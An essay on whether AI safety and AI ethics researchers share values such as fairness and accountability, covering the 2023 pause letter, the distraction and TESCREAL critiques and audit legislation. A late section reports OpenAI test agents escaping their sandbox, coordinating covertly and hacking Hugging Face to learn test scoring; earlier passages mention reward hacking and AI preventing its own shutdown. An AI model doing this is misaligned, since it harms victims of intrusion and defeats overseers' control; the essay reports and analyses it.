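# Justice and Present Harms as Common Ground Between AI Safety and AI Ethics Researchers

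## AI safety, AI ethics and what it means to share a value

AI safety and AI ethics are fields of research on the harm artificial intelligence can cause. AI safety researchers study how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, for example through loss of control or misuse, and how to prevent it. AI ethics scholars study the social harms of AI, such as discrimination, exploitation and surveillance, and who is responsible for them. The two groups have argued publicly since at least 2023. Yet members of both say they want AI to be fair and its developers to be accountable, and both criticize corporate power, meaning the ability of a few companies to decide how to build and use AI without an effective outside check. It is less clear whether they mean the same things by these words, or whether they would still agree if these goals conflicted with something else they want.

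Much of the disagreement is about which harms deserve attention first. Present harms are those that AI systems already cause to identifiable people, such as a job applicant whom screening software rejects because of her race. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a society or the world. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens humanity's survival or its control of its own future.

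### Where the two fields came from

People worried about machines slipping out of human control before AI safety was a field. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in a 1960 essay that more capable machines would bring the "dominance of the machine" nearer, as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts. The modern field's central questions come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could end human history. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei (now head of the AI company Anthropic) and colleagues, turned such worries into five engineering problems, according to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025). One is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its goal without doing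 what its designers wanted. Another is scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system whose work people cannot fully check.

AI ethics has roots in the social study of technology, critical theory and applied ethics. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) write in *Studying People to Study AI* that the field gained momentum once deployed systems began to do visible, documented harm. Two of its best-known figures are the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who showed in 2018 that commercial face-analysis programs misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Gebru later left Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models and founded the Distributed AI Research Institute.

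The fields also publish differently. Ethics scholars have had two peer-reviewed conferences of their own since 2018, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) report in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that safety researchers have no equivalent and often release new work as preprints and blog posts. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues trace the distinctive culture around those posts to the academic study of existential risk and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they will do the most good. They describe a community that spreads its ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. A few organisations,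 including the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, now try to bring the two fields together.

The two groups also get their money from different sources, though the figures are poor. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a table that users of the Effective Altruism Forum maintain, gives estimates of $400 million in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026 for the safety grants of one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, and may count some grants twice. AI companies also employ safety researchers directly. On the ethics side, ten American foundations launched Humanity AI in October 2025, a five-year, $500 million programme that the MacArthur Foundation announced in *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Its roughly $100 million a year will fund work on the arts, labour, democracy, education and security, and only some of it will reach scholars of AI's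 social harms. Universities pay many of those scholars, and neither figure includes that money. Still, the comparison helps explain why people in AI ethics feel outspent.

### Why two camps is too few

Dividing researchers into two camps is convenient but somewhat false. In *Views on AI Aren’t Binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue that public debate led two overlapping communities to see themselves as opposed, especially the dispute over the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. In a longer version, *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), they describe the stereotypes in order to challenge them. The stereotypical ethics scholar cares about bias and inequality, thinks the problems are social, regards recent AI as overhyped and rejects effective altruism. The stereotypical safety researcher cares about extinction, thinks the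 problem is technical, believes the hype and entered the field through effective altruism.

People combine these opinions in different ways. Someone can think that uncontrollable AI might kill everyone and also that AI companies profit from saying so. Someone else can expect AI to take over most paid work soon but regard extinction as a fantasy. Both the political left and the political right include people who take the danger of uncontrollable AI seriously and people who dismiss it.

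Bristow and colleagues also object to the labels. They argue that calling discrimination a "near-term" issue makes those who study it sound short-sighted, even though discrimination will be around for a long time. Reserving the word "safety" for extinction implies that a biased system doesn't threaten the safety of the people it injures. Häggström (2024), who places himself on the safety side, makes a related complaint in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. He argues that "long-term" is the wrong word for dangerous systems that many experts now expect within years. He thinks the fields differ mostly in emphasis.

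Bristow and colleagues do find one real difference between the two groups, which is how likely they think AI agents are to escape human control. Safety researchers tend to believe that agents capable of this will become possible if the technology keeps developing, while ethics scholars tend to put the chance close to zero for the foreseeable future. This is a disagreement about a fact. Suppose two researchers care equally about every person whom AI might hurt, but one puts the chance of an AI takeover this century at ten per cent and the other at one in a million. They will fund different projects and may accuse each other of callousness, although their values are identical. Different priorities are therefore weak evidence of different values.

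Their description of the quarrel should be read with some caution because it draws heavily on newspaper articles, personal blogs and social media posts, and they withheld some references to protect individuals. Such material shows how the loudest people talk but gives little idea of how many agree with them. Other work suggests that the camps are less uniform than they look from outside. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and met more opposition than he had expected to the field's standard views, such as the idea that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist, fit neither stereotype. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, they discuss safety while noting that companies said to be investing in it were cutting other protective staff.

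Definitions do not settle the matter either. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simple view that AI safety includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce the harms AI systems cause. On that view, Buolamwini and Gebru's study of face analysis is safety research. They acknowledge that this fits poorly with how many safety researchers and organisations describe their own field.

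Roytburg and Miller found that authors in each field write mostly with others in that field. "AI safety" and "AI ethics" are still adequate names for groups with different habits, colleagues and funders, as long as nobody infers a person's opinions from their group.

### What shared principles do for experts

Political scientists have a reason to care whether experts hold values in common. Haas (1992), in *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, asked how specialists come to influence states, and his answer turned on what he called an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain. Its members share four things:

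- principled beliefs, which give them a moral reason to act;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problem and what would relieve it;
- standards for judging whether a claim is sound;
- a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of problems to which they apply their competence in the belief that people will be better off for it.

Governments turn to such networks when they face a technical problem they do not understand. In one of Haas's cases, the protection of the ozone layer, specialists helped officials see what was at stake and which policies to consider.

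Shared principled beliefs are only part of what defines an epistemic community. Haas sorts groups by whether they share values, causal beliefs, both or neither. He classes people who share values but not causal beliefs as interest groups and social movements. He expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from a debate if the evidence undermines their account of causes, whereas an interest group would carry on.

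If Bristow and colleagues are right that safety researchers and ethics scholars disagree mainly about how likely AI is to escape control, then the two groups would not form an epistemic community in Haas's sense even if they agreed completely on fairness and accountability. They would look more like a movement, able to press a legislature through their numbers and the surprise of old opponents campaigning together, but unable to offer a single expert diagnosis.

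Later and related work suggests that a group needs less agreement to have influence. Cross (2013), in *Rethinking Epistemic Communities*, holds that such communities vary in influence rather than simply existing or not. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American specialists who helped develop the idea of nuclear arms control were really several factions with common ground against their rivals. Haas himself mentions natural scientists who joined an alliance against pollution in the Mediterranean while sharing only some of the beliefs of the ecologists they worked with. So partial agreement can have effects, though how far it can go depends on what the members agree about.

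### Four tests, and a law on audits

Saying that two groups share a value may simply mean that both use the same word. A fuller claim is that both profess the value, mean the same thing by it, give it weight against their other aims, and make some sacrifice to act on it together.

Professing a value is weak evidence of holding it, since companies under criticism also speak up for fairness and accountability. Many people who appear to agree on a value mean different things by it. Fairness requires that AI's benefits, burdens and errors not fall unjustly on some groups. Ethics scholars who call for fairness usually have in mind groups that already suffer discrimination, while a safety researcher may count future generations as a group on whom people today unjustly impose a risk. Roytburg and Miller describe a similar split over the causes of failure. Safety researchers often trace a bad outcome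 to a badly specified objective, whereas ethics scholars trace it to social arrangements that carry old inequities into the machine, and ask whose interests the objective served.

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes that parties to a legal dispute often agree on the result, and on modest reasons for it, without agreeing on anything fundamental. When an abstraction divides them, they move to something more specific. He thinks this promotes social stability and lets people who differ show each other respect. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), he adds the opposite case, in which people agree on an abstract phrase such as "equality under the law" and leave its application open. Safety researchers and ethics scholars could agree in either way. They might back the same bill while each group rejects the other's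 reasons, or sign a declaration for "fair and accountable AI" and disagree about every particular.

An ethics scholar and a safety researcher might both support a bill that would require AI developers to open their systems and records to outside auditors. The scholar supports it because auditors could catch discrimination, and the researcher because they could catch dangerous capabilities in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Both testify in favour and say that developers must be accountable. They pass the test of profession because they state the same value, but a listener learns very little from this about what each of them values.

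Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to others who can impose consequences for it. The ethics scholar and the safety researcher both want this. The ethics scholar has in mind auditors who sample the decisions of a hiring system already in use, compare rejection rates across groups and publish the results, so that rejected applicants can sue. The safety researcher has in mind auditors who examine a model before its release to see whether it would help a novice make a pathogen or hide its actions from its operators. She wants them to report confidentially to a government agency, because a published recipe would help an attacker. The two share a core meaning of accountability but disagree about whom the developer must answer to and for what, so they only partly mean the same thing by the word.

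Now the committee offers to pass the bill if the audits apply only to models that cost more than a certain sum to train. This would exempt cheap hiring software but give the safety researcher everything she wanted. If she values accountability only as protection against catastrophe, she has every reason to accept. If she values it in itself, she has some reason to refuse, or at least to bargain on behalf of job applicants. The ethics scholar faces the same kind of choice if the committee offers audits only for hiring and lending software. Both can show that they value accountability in itself without rejecting the compromise outright, since half a law may be better than none, but each has to give up something for the part of the bill that serves the other.

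Joint action is the hardest of the four to interpret. Suppose both witnesses turn down their own half of the bill, lose it, and keep campaigning together for the whole. That is strong evidence of a shared value, because each gave up something they wanted, but it isn't proof. Each may be defending the other's clause because they expect a favour in return, which is ordinary political bargaining and needs no common principle. Support that continues when neither expects a favour would be more convincing.

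If the two agree on the original bill but share no value behind it, they have an incompletely theorized agreement. The developers would face the same audits either way. A shared value matters later, when someone proposes an amendment that separates the two purposes or a question comes up that the bill does not cover. Allies who share a value can then work out a joint answer from it instead of negotiating again.

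### The evidence and its weak points

Published arguments can show that concern for present harms is consistent with concern for catastrophe, or even that one principle supports both. This does not establish that many researchers hold that principle, since people who write essays on reconciliation are not a random sample of either field.

Studies of published papers cover far more people, but what people work on is an indirect sign of what they value. The results also depend heavily on how analysts separate safety from ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count all papers at FAccT and AIES as ethics, including those on catastrophic risk. Roytburg and Miller leave out preprints, where a good deal of safety work appears. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh state that only sociological or anthropological fieldwork could establish whether the two communities' moral outlooks can be reconciled.

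Surveys and interviews give more direct evidence of shared values, because researchers can ask people what they believe and why, but the results depend on who answers. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 experts and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through the conference of an association that exists to unite the two fields. People who chose to attend were probably friendlier to the other field than the average colleague who stayed away. The survey also grouped people by type of research (technical, sociotechnical, governance or normative), and these categories only roughly match the division between safety and ethics.

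Experiments can establish cause and effect, such as whether reading about extinction makes people care less about discrimination. But the subjects are usually members of the public who read a short text, while the dispute is about researchers, funders and legislators over years.

Joint statements show that named people from both fields accepted the same wording at the same time. But signing takes little effort, and drafters who want many signatures choose wording vague enough to attract them. Joint campaigns on laws and company conduct bear most directly on the tests of weight and joint action, because participants give up time, money and sometimes friends. But a common opponent can hold a campaign together without a common value, and researchers who look for campaigns seldom hear of alliances that broke down in private.

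## Why each side doubts the other's priorities

The public quarrel took shape in March 2023 around *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outsiders would audit whether companies followed them. If companies would not stop voluntarily, the letter said, governments should make them. It also called for new regulators, liability for harm that AI causes, tracking of large stocks of computing power, and watermarks to tell synthetic media from real. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, signed early, and the number of signatures later passed 31,000.

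The Future of Life Institute's open letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the hazards of large language models by Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues, to support its claim that AI poses profound risks. The four objected within days, in a reply published on 31 March by Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They agreed with the letter's call for watermarks, which their paper had also proposed, but wrote that hype and fearmongering overshadowed its sensible recommendations and that it addressed none of the harms already under way. They listed companies exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media reproducing old forms of oppression, and a few people gathering more power. They asked for rules that would make companies disclose synthetic media, document their training data and answer for what their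 products produce. They also wanted a say for the people whom AI affects most, including migrants at digitally policed borders, artists, gig workers and the workers who filter the output of generative systems.

The two groups agreed on more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Both refused to leave the decisions to "unelected tech leaders", a phrase from the letter that Gebru and her co-authors quoted with approval. Both wanted companies to bear responsibility for harm. The reply overstated one point, since the institute did raise propaganda and ask for liability. Still, the institute left out discrimination, the workers and artists, and it wrote of giving society a chance to adapt to AI. Gebru and her co-authors rejected the idea of adapting because they thought it treated choices that companies made for profit as inevitable.

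The think tank answered its critics the same day in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). It called discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and damage to workers and the environment deeply concerning, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI. These assurances did not satisfy Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the paper. She told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter asserted a set of priorities, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

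### The distraction argument

Mitchell's complaint is part of a wider argument that attention to future catastrophe takes attention, money and law-making away from present harms. The argument depends on three premises: that attention and money are limited, that warnings of catastrophe take up a good deal of both, and that they take it from work on present harms rather than from the many other things ministers deal with. People who make the argument usually defend the second premise and take the third for granted.

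AlgorithmWatch is a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making. Its paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) takes long-term risks seriously and would borrow forecasting methods from other fields. It grants that work on accountability today and research on long-term safety could inform each other, but argues that cooperation breaks down once someone ranks existential risk as categorically more important than present harm, because present harms then lose every comparison. As evidence that people who rank things this way have influence, it cites Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of effective altruism and put $336 million into AI safety research. The foundation's fellowship programme also placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before he became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI.

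This shows that safety funders have money and access. It doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to research on discrimination, since a foundation that cares mainly about extinction might have spent it on pandemics. The staff cuts that Lazar and Nelson noted at AI companies are the closest thing to direct evidence, but the companies may have wanted to save on salaries anyway.

According to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, Gebru has recently said that politicians now legislate from company press releases instead of consulting mathematicians, and that the gap between a technical announcement and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders keeps shrinking. On this account, the result is bad law as well as neglect. She also told CNN, according to Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, that once officials treat AI mainly as a matter of national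 security, they can take decisions about it out of public debate, and discrimination and opaque decisions get less attention.

Safety researchers usually reply, as the Future of Life Institute did in 2023, that the two problems are not mutually exclusive. That is true of the problems, but it doesn't answer the point about budgets. A better reply is that alarm can increase the total available for both. *The Other AIs*, a hostile essay The Contrarian published in September 2026, conceded that the latest wave of fear had led more lawmakers to talk seriously about regulation. Experiments have tested whether reading about extinction makes the public care less about present harms, but nobody can run such a test on a foundation's budget.

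### Doom as advertising

Many ethics scholars also suspect that AI companies benefit from issuing warnings of extinction, because the warnings make their products seem powerful and so attract investors. In *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, Bristow and colleagues accept much of this argument. They write that talk of existential risk helps AI companies shape regulation, attract recruits and raise money, and that well-meaning academics can unintentionally promote corporate interests.

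The suspicion grew after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Forlini (2026) reported in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that the post had over 150 million views within two days. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction within a decade above ten per cent.

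Later that month President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed voluntary safety standards. Two days later, in Amy Goodman's (2026) *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, Gebru said that the executives were marketing faulty, unreliable systems as superintelligent and lobbying to police themselves so that nobody would hold them liable under existing law. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In November Gil Duran (2026) introduced another interview with her, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, by asking whether the apocalyptic story was a scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power.

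Bender objects to how news coverage decided who counted as an expert. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, she says reporters treated industry insiders with awe, whether they were enthusiasts or pessimists, and ignored critics or put them in a sceptics' corner.

The safety side answers that a claim can be convenient and still be true. A tobacco company would profit from a rumour that its rival's cigarettes cause cancer, but the rumour would be true. The safety side also argues that many of the people who give warnings gain nothing from them. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he left, shortly before the company was due to sell stock to the public, and he accused both his employers of gambling with people's lives. The pause that the Future of Life Institute demanded in 2023 would have cost the leading companies money.

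Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he is sincere but poor evidence that he is right, and Forlini complains that he produced no documents, named no project to shut down and proposed no law. Gebru's suspicion fits what the executives did. People who say their product may kill everyone but accept only unenforceable rules give others reason to conclude that they either doubt the danger or expect someone else to deal with it. The charge is therefore much stronger against companies than against researchers who work outside them.

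### The charge of ideology

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in a 2024 paper. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's web page about the paper, they argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do whatever people can do, is rooted in the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. Their acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance people. Longtermists hold that how our actions affect the far future is among the most important considerations in ethics.

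Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, sets out Gebru and Torres's argument. The seven outlooks descend from transhumanism, which eugenicists developed, and their followers overlap today. They share a picture of the future that ranges from paradise to doom. Gebru and Torres find that people in these circles are still preoccupied with ranking people by intelligence, as eugenicists were. Billionaires who hold some of these beliefs have spent tens of billions of dollars supporting them, and Gebru and Torres argue that much of this money has driven the race to AGI. Companies can then use the word "safety" to present themselves as guardians of humanity while they make unsafe products. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views.

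Ozy Brennan gives the fullest reply in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*. Brennan finds the label useful only for showing outsiders the assumptions that both sides of Silicon Valley's disputes take for granted. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it kills people, yet both assume that human minds are not special and that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else. But people who hold one of the seven beliefs don't necessarily hold the rest. Effective altruists often worry about AI without wanting to settle space, and Brennan notes that their large funders divide grants between causes that help people now and causes that mostly help people later. Brennan thinks the real dispute with Torres is over a factual question, whether AI might threaten human survival within a few decades.

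Brennan is right that an idea's origins don't determine whether it is true. But Brennan's claim that philosophy hardly enters into the dispute goes too far, and Brennan admits elsewhere in the essay that longtermism may change a person's priorities. The history of eugenic thinking also gives people from groups that eugenicists targeted a fair reason to ask who will live in the future they should help save.

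One part of Gebru and Torres's argument does not depend on the history, so a safety researcher who has never thought about eugenics could accept it. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a stated purpose. Nobody can write an adequate test for a system that is supposed to do anything, so its builders cannot know that it is safe.

### Safety on whose terms

Some critics accept the word "safety" but object to how a small group has defined it. Lazar and Nelson made this objection in *Science* in 2023, when the British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI and was planning a summit on its safety. They argued that officials and companies were setting research priorities around a technical agenda that could not answer the critical questions. In their view, only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies the technology together with the people and institutions around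 it, could limit either current or future dangers.

Their premise is that safety depends on how people use a system as well as on its internal workings. If so, machine learning specialists lack some of the necessary knowledge, and the people on whom the system is used have some of it. In its account of a workshop on the subject, the Stanford Center for Ethics in Society similarly observes that much AI safety work leaves out community advocacy groups, which may know a great deal.

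The obvious remedy is to widen the definition of AI safety. In November 2023 Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, counted threats to individuals, communities and vulnerable populations as safety risks alongside threats to humanity. Chen (2023), the policy director of the research institute Data & Society, objected in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that Harris still anchored policy to the idea of "safe AI", even though she mentioned current harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, by contrast, want researchers to give bias, misinformation and privacy the same standing as any other safety problem and to judge every project on its merits. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* tries to do this in practice by listing research areas that would extend safety work to the social systems in which people use AI.

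Widening the definition of safety answers only half of the objection, because the same people still decide which problems come first and how much risk is acceptable. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who has worked with Google and co-founded the company Adaption, raised this concern about the calls for a slowdown in September 2026. She told NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that a few large companies were proposing to set the pace for everyone else, which would leave some people with less access to AI than others. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 proposals called for independent experts, auditors and regulators, but did not include a role for people such as hospital patients or warehouse workers.

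### What AI can do

Much of the argument so far depends on disagreement about how capable AI is. Gebru and her co-authors wrote in 2023 that exaggerating the abilities of language models leads people to trust them uncritically. Loi and colleagues object to what they call technological determinism, in which people treat the arrival of superintelligence as settled and fit every policy around it. They think policy should help decide whether it arrives. Their objection applies better to some executives than to people who have asked for a halt. Hooker cites GPT-2 as a false alarm. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, thought it too dangerous to release, and people have since released many stronger models without disaster.

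Safety researchers think that ethics scholars respond to their concerns more with mockery than with argument. According to Bristow and colleagues, they complain that these scholars dismiss language models with phrases such as "spicy autocorrect" and never seriously consider whether the models could become the core of autonomous agents. In its 2023 answers, the Future of Life Institute admitted that it might be wrong about AGI, but added that nobody knew the upper limit of these systems and that people could already do harm with the existing ones.

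GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, which for a while seemed to support the doubters, and two of President Trump's advisers announced that the pessimists had been wrong. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Many had pushed back their forecasts for AGI slightly, but they hadn't changed their minds about the risk. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the case for concern "isn't about imminence", and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought that AGI within even thirty years would justify putting many more people to work on safety.

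Then in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face, where Mitchell worked when she criticised the pause letter. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test was scored.

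Critics of doom talk did not read this as a defeat. In a September interview with WIRED, excerpted on Mastodon by Dave Moskovitz (2026), one of AI's fiercest critics asked, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" When a bridge falls, investigators ask who built it so badly, not whether it was ethical or why it chose to fall. The writer for The Contrarian similarly read OpenAI's account of the hack as myth-making and called superintelligence an "accountability sink", Dan Davies's term for something people can pass blame onto until the blame disappears.

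The bridge comparison is right to blame OpenAI, which built the agents, ran them and failed to contain them. But it is misleading as a description of what happened, because the agents searched for a way out and coordinated with one another, which bridges cannot do. Engineers who want to prevent another break-in have to understand how the agents did both. The incident seriously damages the view that current systems are too feeble to do anything important against their operators' wishes. It is much weaker evidence for extinction, because agents that break into a company to learn how a test works are far less capable than agents that could overpower a government and keep it down.

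Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about language models, took a position in between. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes his opinion that Coxon exaggerated what AI was likely to do soon but gave a disconcerting and plausible account of how the leading laboratories think.

The break-in also fits badly into the usual division of harms. Safety researchers had predicted something like it, but it had an identifiable victim and so met the ethics scholars' standard that harms be real and present. If the safety researchers are right about capability, the ethics scholars' demand that builders answer for what they build becomes more urgent, since a company that cannot contain its agents has more to answer for than one whose chatbot makes mistakes.

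### Larger stakes

Safety researchers think catastrophe should obviously come first because extinction is irreversible. If a woman loses her job to a biased program, a court can compensate her and the company can fix the program. Brennan explains that engineers can switch off and debug an ordinary program that malfunctions, but an AI system with the wrong goals might prevent them from switching it off. Bristow and colleagues report that safety researchers commonly compare working on algorithmic bias alone to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

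The argument is often mathematical, with the value of a precaution equal to the reduction in the probability of disaster multiplied by the number of lives at stake. The result depends heavily on the inputs. With about eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves an expected 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million, lives. Lowering it by one in a billion saves an expected eight. But anyone who also counts a quadrillion people who might live in the future gets a million lives from that same reduction, and can use that figure to outweigh almost any good that a government could do today.

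Loi and colleagues attack the second kind of calculation because multiplying any chance of extinction, however speculative, by an almost endless future makes it humanity's first priority. They also object to the probabilities. We know the odds of a coin toss from many past tosses, but nobody has watched many civilisations build AGI, so the figures rest on experts' personal judgement. The commentator at Talking Points Memo was ruder about the percentages that AI researchers exchanged after Coxon's post, comparing the exchange to a late-night student argument. The commentator also agreed with Marcus that most of these researchers know little about the fields from which they expect disaster to come.

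Brennan answers that tiny probabilities are a concern for philosophy seminars, and that most people who worry about AI expect it to become dangerous this century and would not reorganise their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance. This answers half of the criticism effectively, because someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of more than ten per cent within a decade can justify putting AI first for the sake of people now living. But it does not defend the estimate itself. If the true figure is one in a million, the case for putting AI first again depends on the trillions of unborn people whom Brennan had set aside.

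Loi and colleagues also hold that no amount of benefit elsewhere can outweigh some things, such as a person's dignity, and that a method that only adds up quantities will always undervalue them. Many philosophers would agree. Defenders of rights also have strong reason to fear extinction, because an AI that killed everyone would violate everyone's rights. They disagree with those who add up harms and benefits mainly about small risks of huge losses, when acting on the risk means tolerating a definite wrong to someone now.

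### Fewer people

Another reason for putting catastrophe first is that so few people work on it, and the same effort does more good in a neglected field. Brennan compares this to picking apples, where it is better to take the low ones from many trees than to strip a single tree to the top. By the same reasoning, if enough people worked on catastrophe, the next researcher would do more good on something else.

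Ethics scholars are astonished to hear that safety researchers feel neglected. Loi and colleagues say that longtermists and effective altruists receive disproportionate resources, and many scholars who warned about algorithmic harms struggled for attention and funding, or lost their jobs at companies that now invest in alignment. Bristow and colleagues note that safety researchers dispute whether the imbalance exists.

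Both sides can be right. A safety researcher who feels neglected is probably comparing the number of people working to control advanced AI with the far larger number working to make it more powerful. An ethics scholar who feels outspent is thinking of foundation grants and meetings with ministers. Neglect also changes over time. After Coxon's post, which got 150 million views, it was hard to argue that the public had not heard of the risk, although publicity doesn't by itself produce trained researchers.

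### From justice to engineering

Safety researchers sometimes complain that they would gladly act on the ethics scholars' demands if they knew what to build. A programmer can rewrite a badly specified objective but not the labour market, and if scholars trace a failure to long-standing social inequity, it isn't clear what she should do. Brennan similarly objects that Torres speaks of deliberative democracy, Indigenous wisdom and attunement to nature but gives few details of what a society that followed them would look like. The Stanford account is friendlier, but it also leaves open what precise role advocacy groups should have and how citizens could stay engaged with the rules that guide a model's training, as they do with a constitution.

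The complaint is fair to only some of the literature. Documenting training data, as Gebru and her co-authors demanded in 2023, is a concrete task. So is building systems with a defined purpose and testing them for it, as Gebru and Torres proposed that companies do. AlgorithmWatch develops tools for assessing a system's effect on fundamental rights, and has examined how chatbots handled regional elections in Germany and a national election in Switzerland. It found that the safeguards against election misinformation failed to recognise and protect regional candidates, a fault that an engineer could start to fix immediately.

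Both sides can be vague. Mitchell complained in 2023 that nobody could tell what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant in the Future of Life Institute's open letter. The institute suggested a limit on training computation, which is a usable rule, but the letter's central demand did not include it. In 2026, Forlini criticized Coxon for offering regulators nothing to act on, which is the same criticism safety researchers make of justice scholars.

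Some demands for justice will never become engineering problems because they are about who owns the systems, who may refuse them and who can sue. A researcher who considers only problems that code can solve leaves these demands out, and so has already made a judgment about which harms matter. Lazar and Nelson would say that such demands are a reason for safety research to include lawyers and sociologists.

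### The cost of a political label

Most people in the United States associate the vocabulary of social justice with the left. Some supporters of action on catastrophic risk therefore fear that an alliance with ethics scholars would lose them conservative votes they need. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* gives an example of the reaction they fear. In March 2024 Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, ridiculed the widening of the term. He thought it absurd to put the survival of civilisation in the same category as the number of Muslim women in headscarves who appear in pictures of car mechanics, and he blamed people obsessed with diversity policy. Bristow and colleagues have a less partisan version of the worry. They point to climate change and the Covid-19 pandemic, where people who might have cooperated split into political camps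 and the collective response suffered.

But leaving out justice has not won safety researchers much goodwill on the right. When David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, declared in 2025 that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", he was attacking predictions of AGI, not diversity. Silence on discrimination also loses safety researchers support on the left. Talking Points Memo reported that left-leaning critics dismissed Coxon's warning almost by reflex as another attempt by oligarchs to frighten people. In September 2026 a bipartisan safety bill was before Congress, though it had stalled, and Bernie Sanders had visited Yudkowsky's research institute. The issue's political alignment is less settled than either fear implies.

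### Facts, values and trust

Several of these doubts are about factual questions that evidence could in principle answer, such as whether AI agents could escape control permanently, whether warnings of extinction divert money from other work, and whether the language of justice loses votes. The Hugging Face break-in has already narrowed the disagreement about capability, but not about extinction.

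Other doubts would remain no matter how much evidence there was. Two people who agreed on every probability could still disagree about how much people not yet born count, whether a large benefit can ever justify violating someone's rights, and whether experts may decide for everyone how much risk is tolerable. The objection that safety researchers define safety without the people AI harms is mostly of this kind, because it is about who has the right to decide and would stand even if the experts made excellent decisions.

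The charges of advertising and ideology are about trust, and they make the factual questions harder to settle. Most of what anyone knows about the newest systems comes from the companies that sell them. A scholar who believes that those companies profit from fear will doubt their reports of dangerous behaviour, even though such reports are the evidence most likely to change her mind. Investigations by outsiders such as METR help, but less so if she thinks the outsiders come from the same circle.

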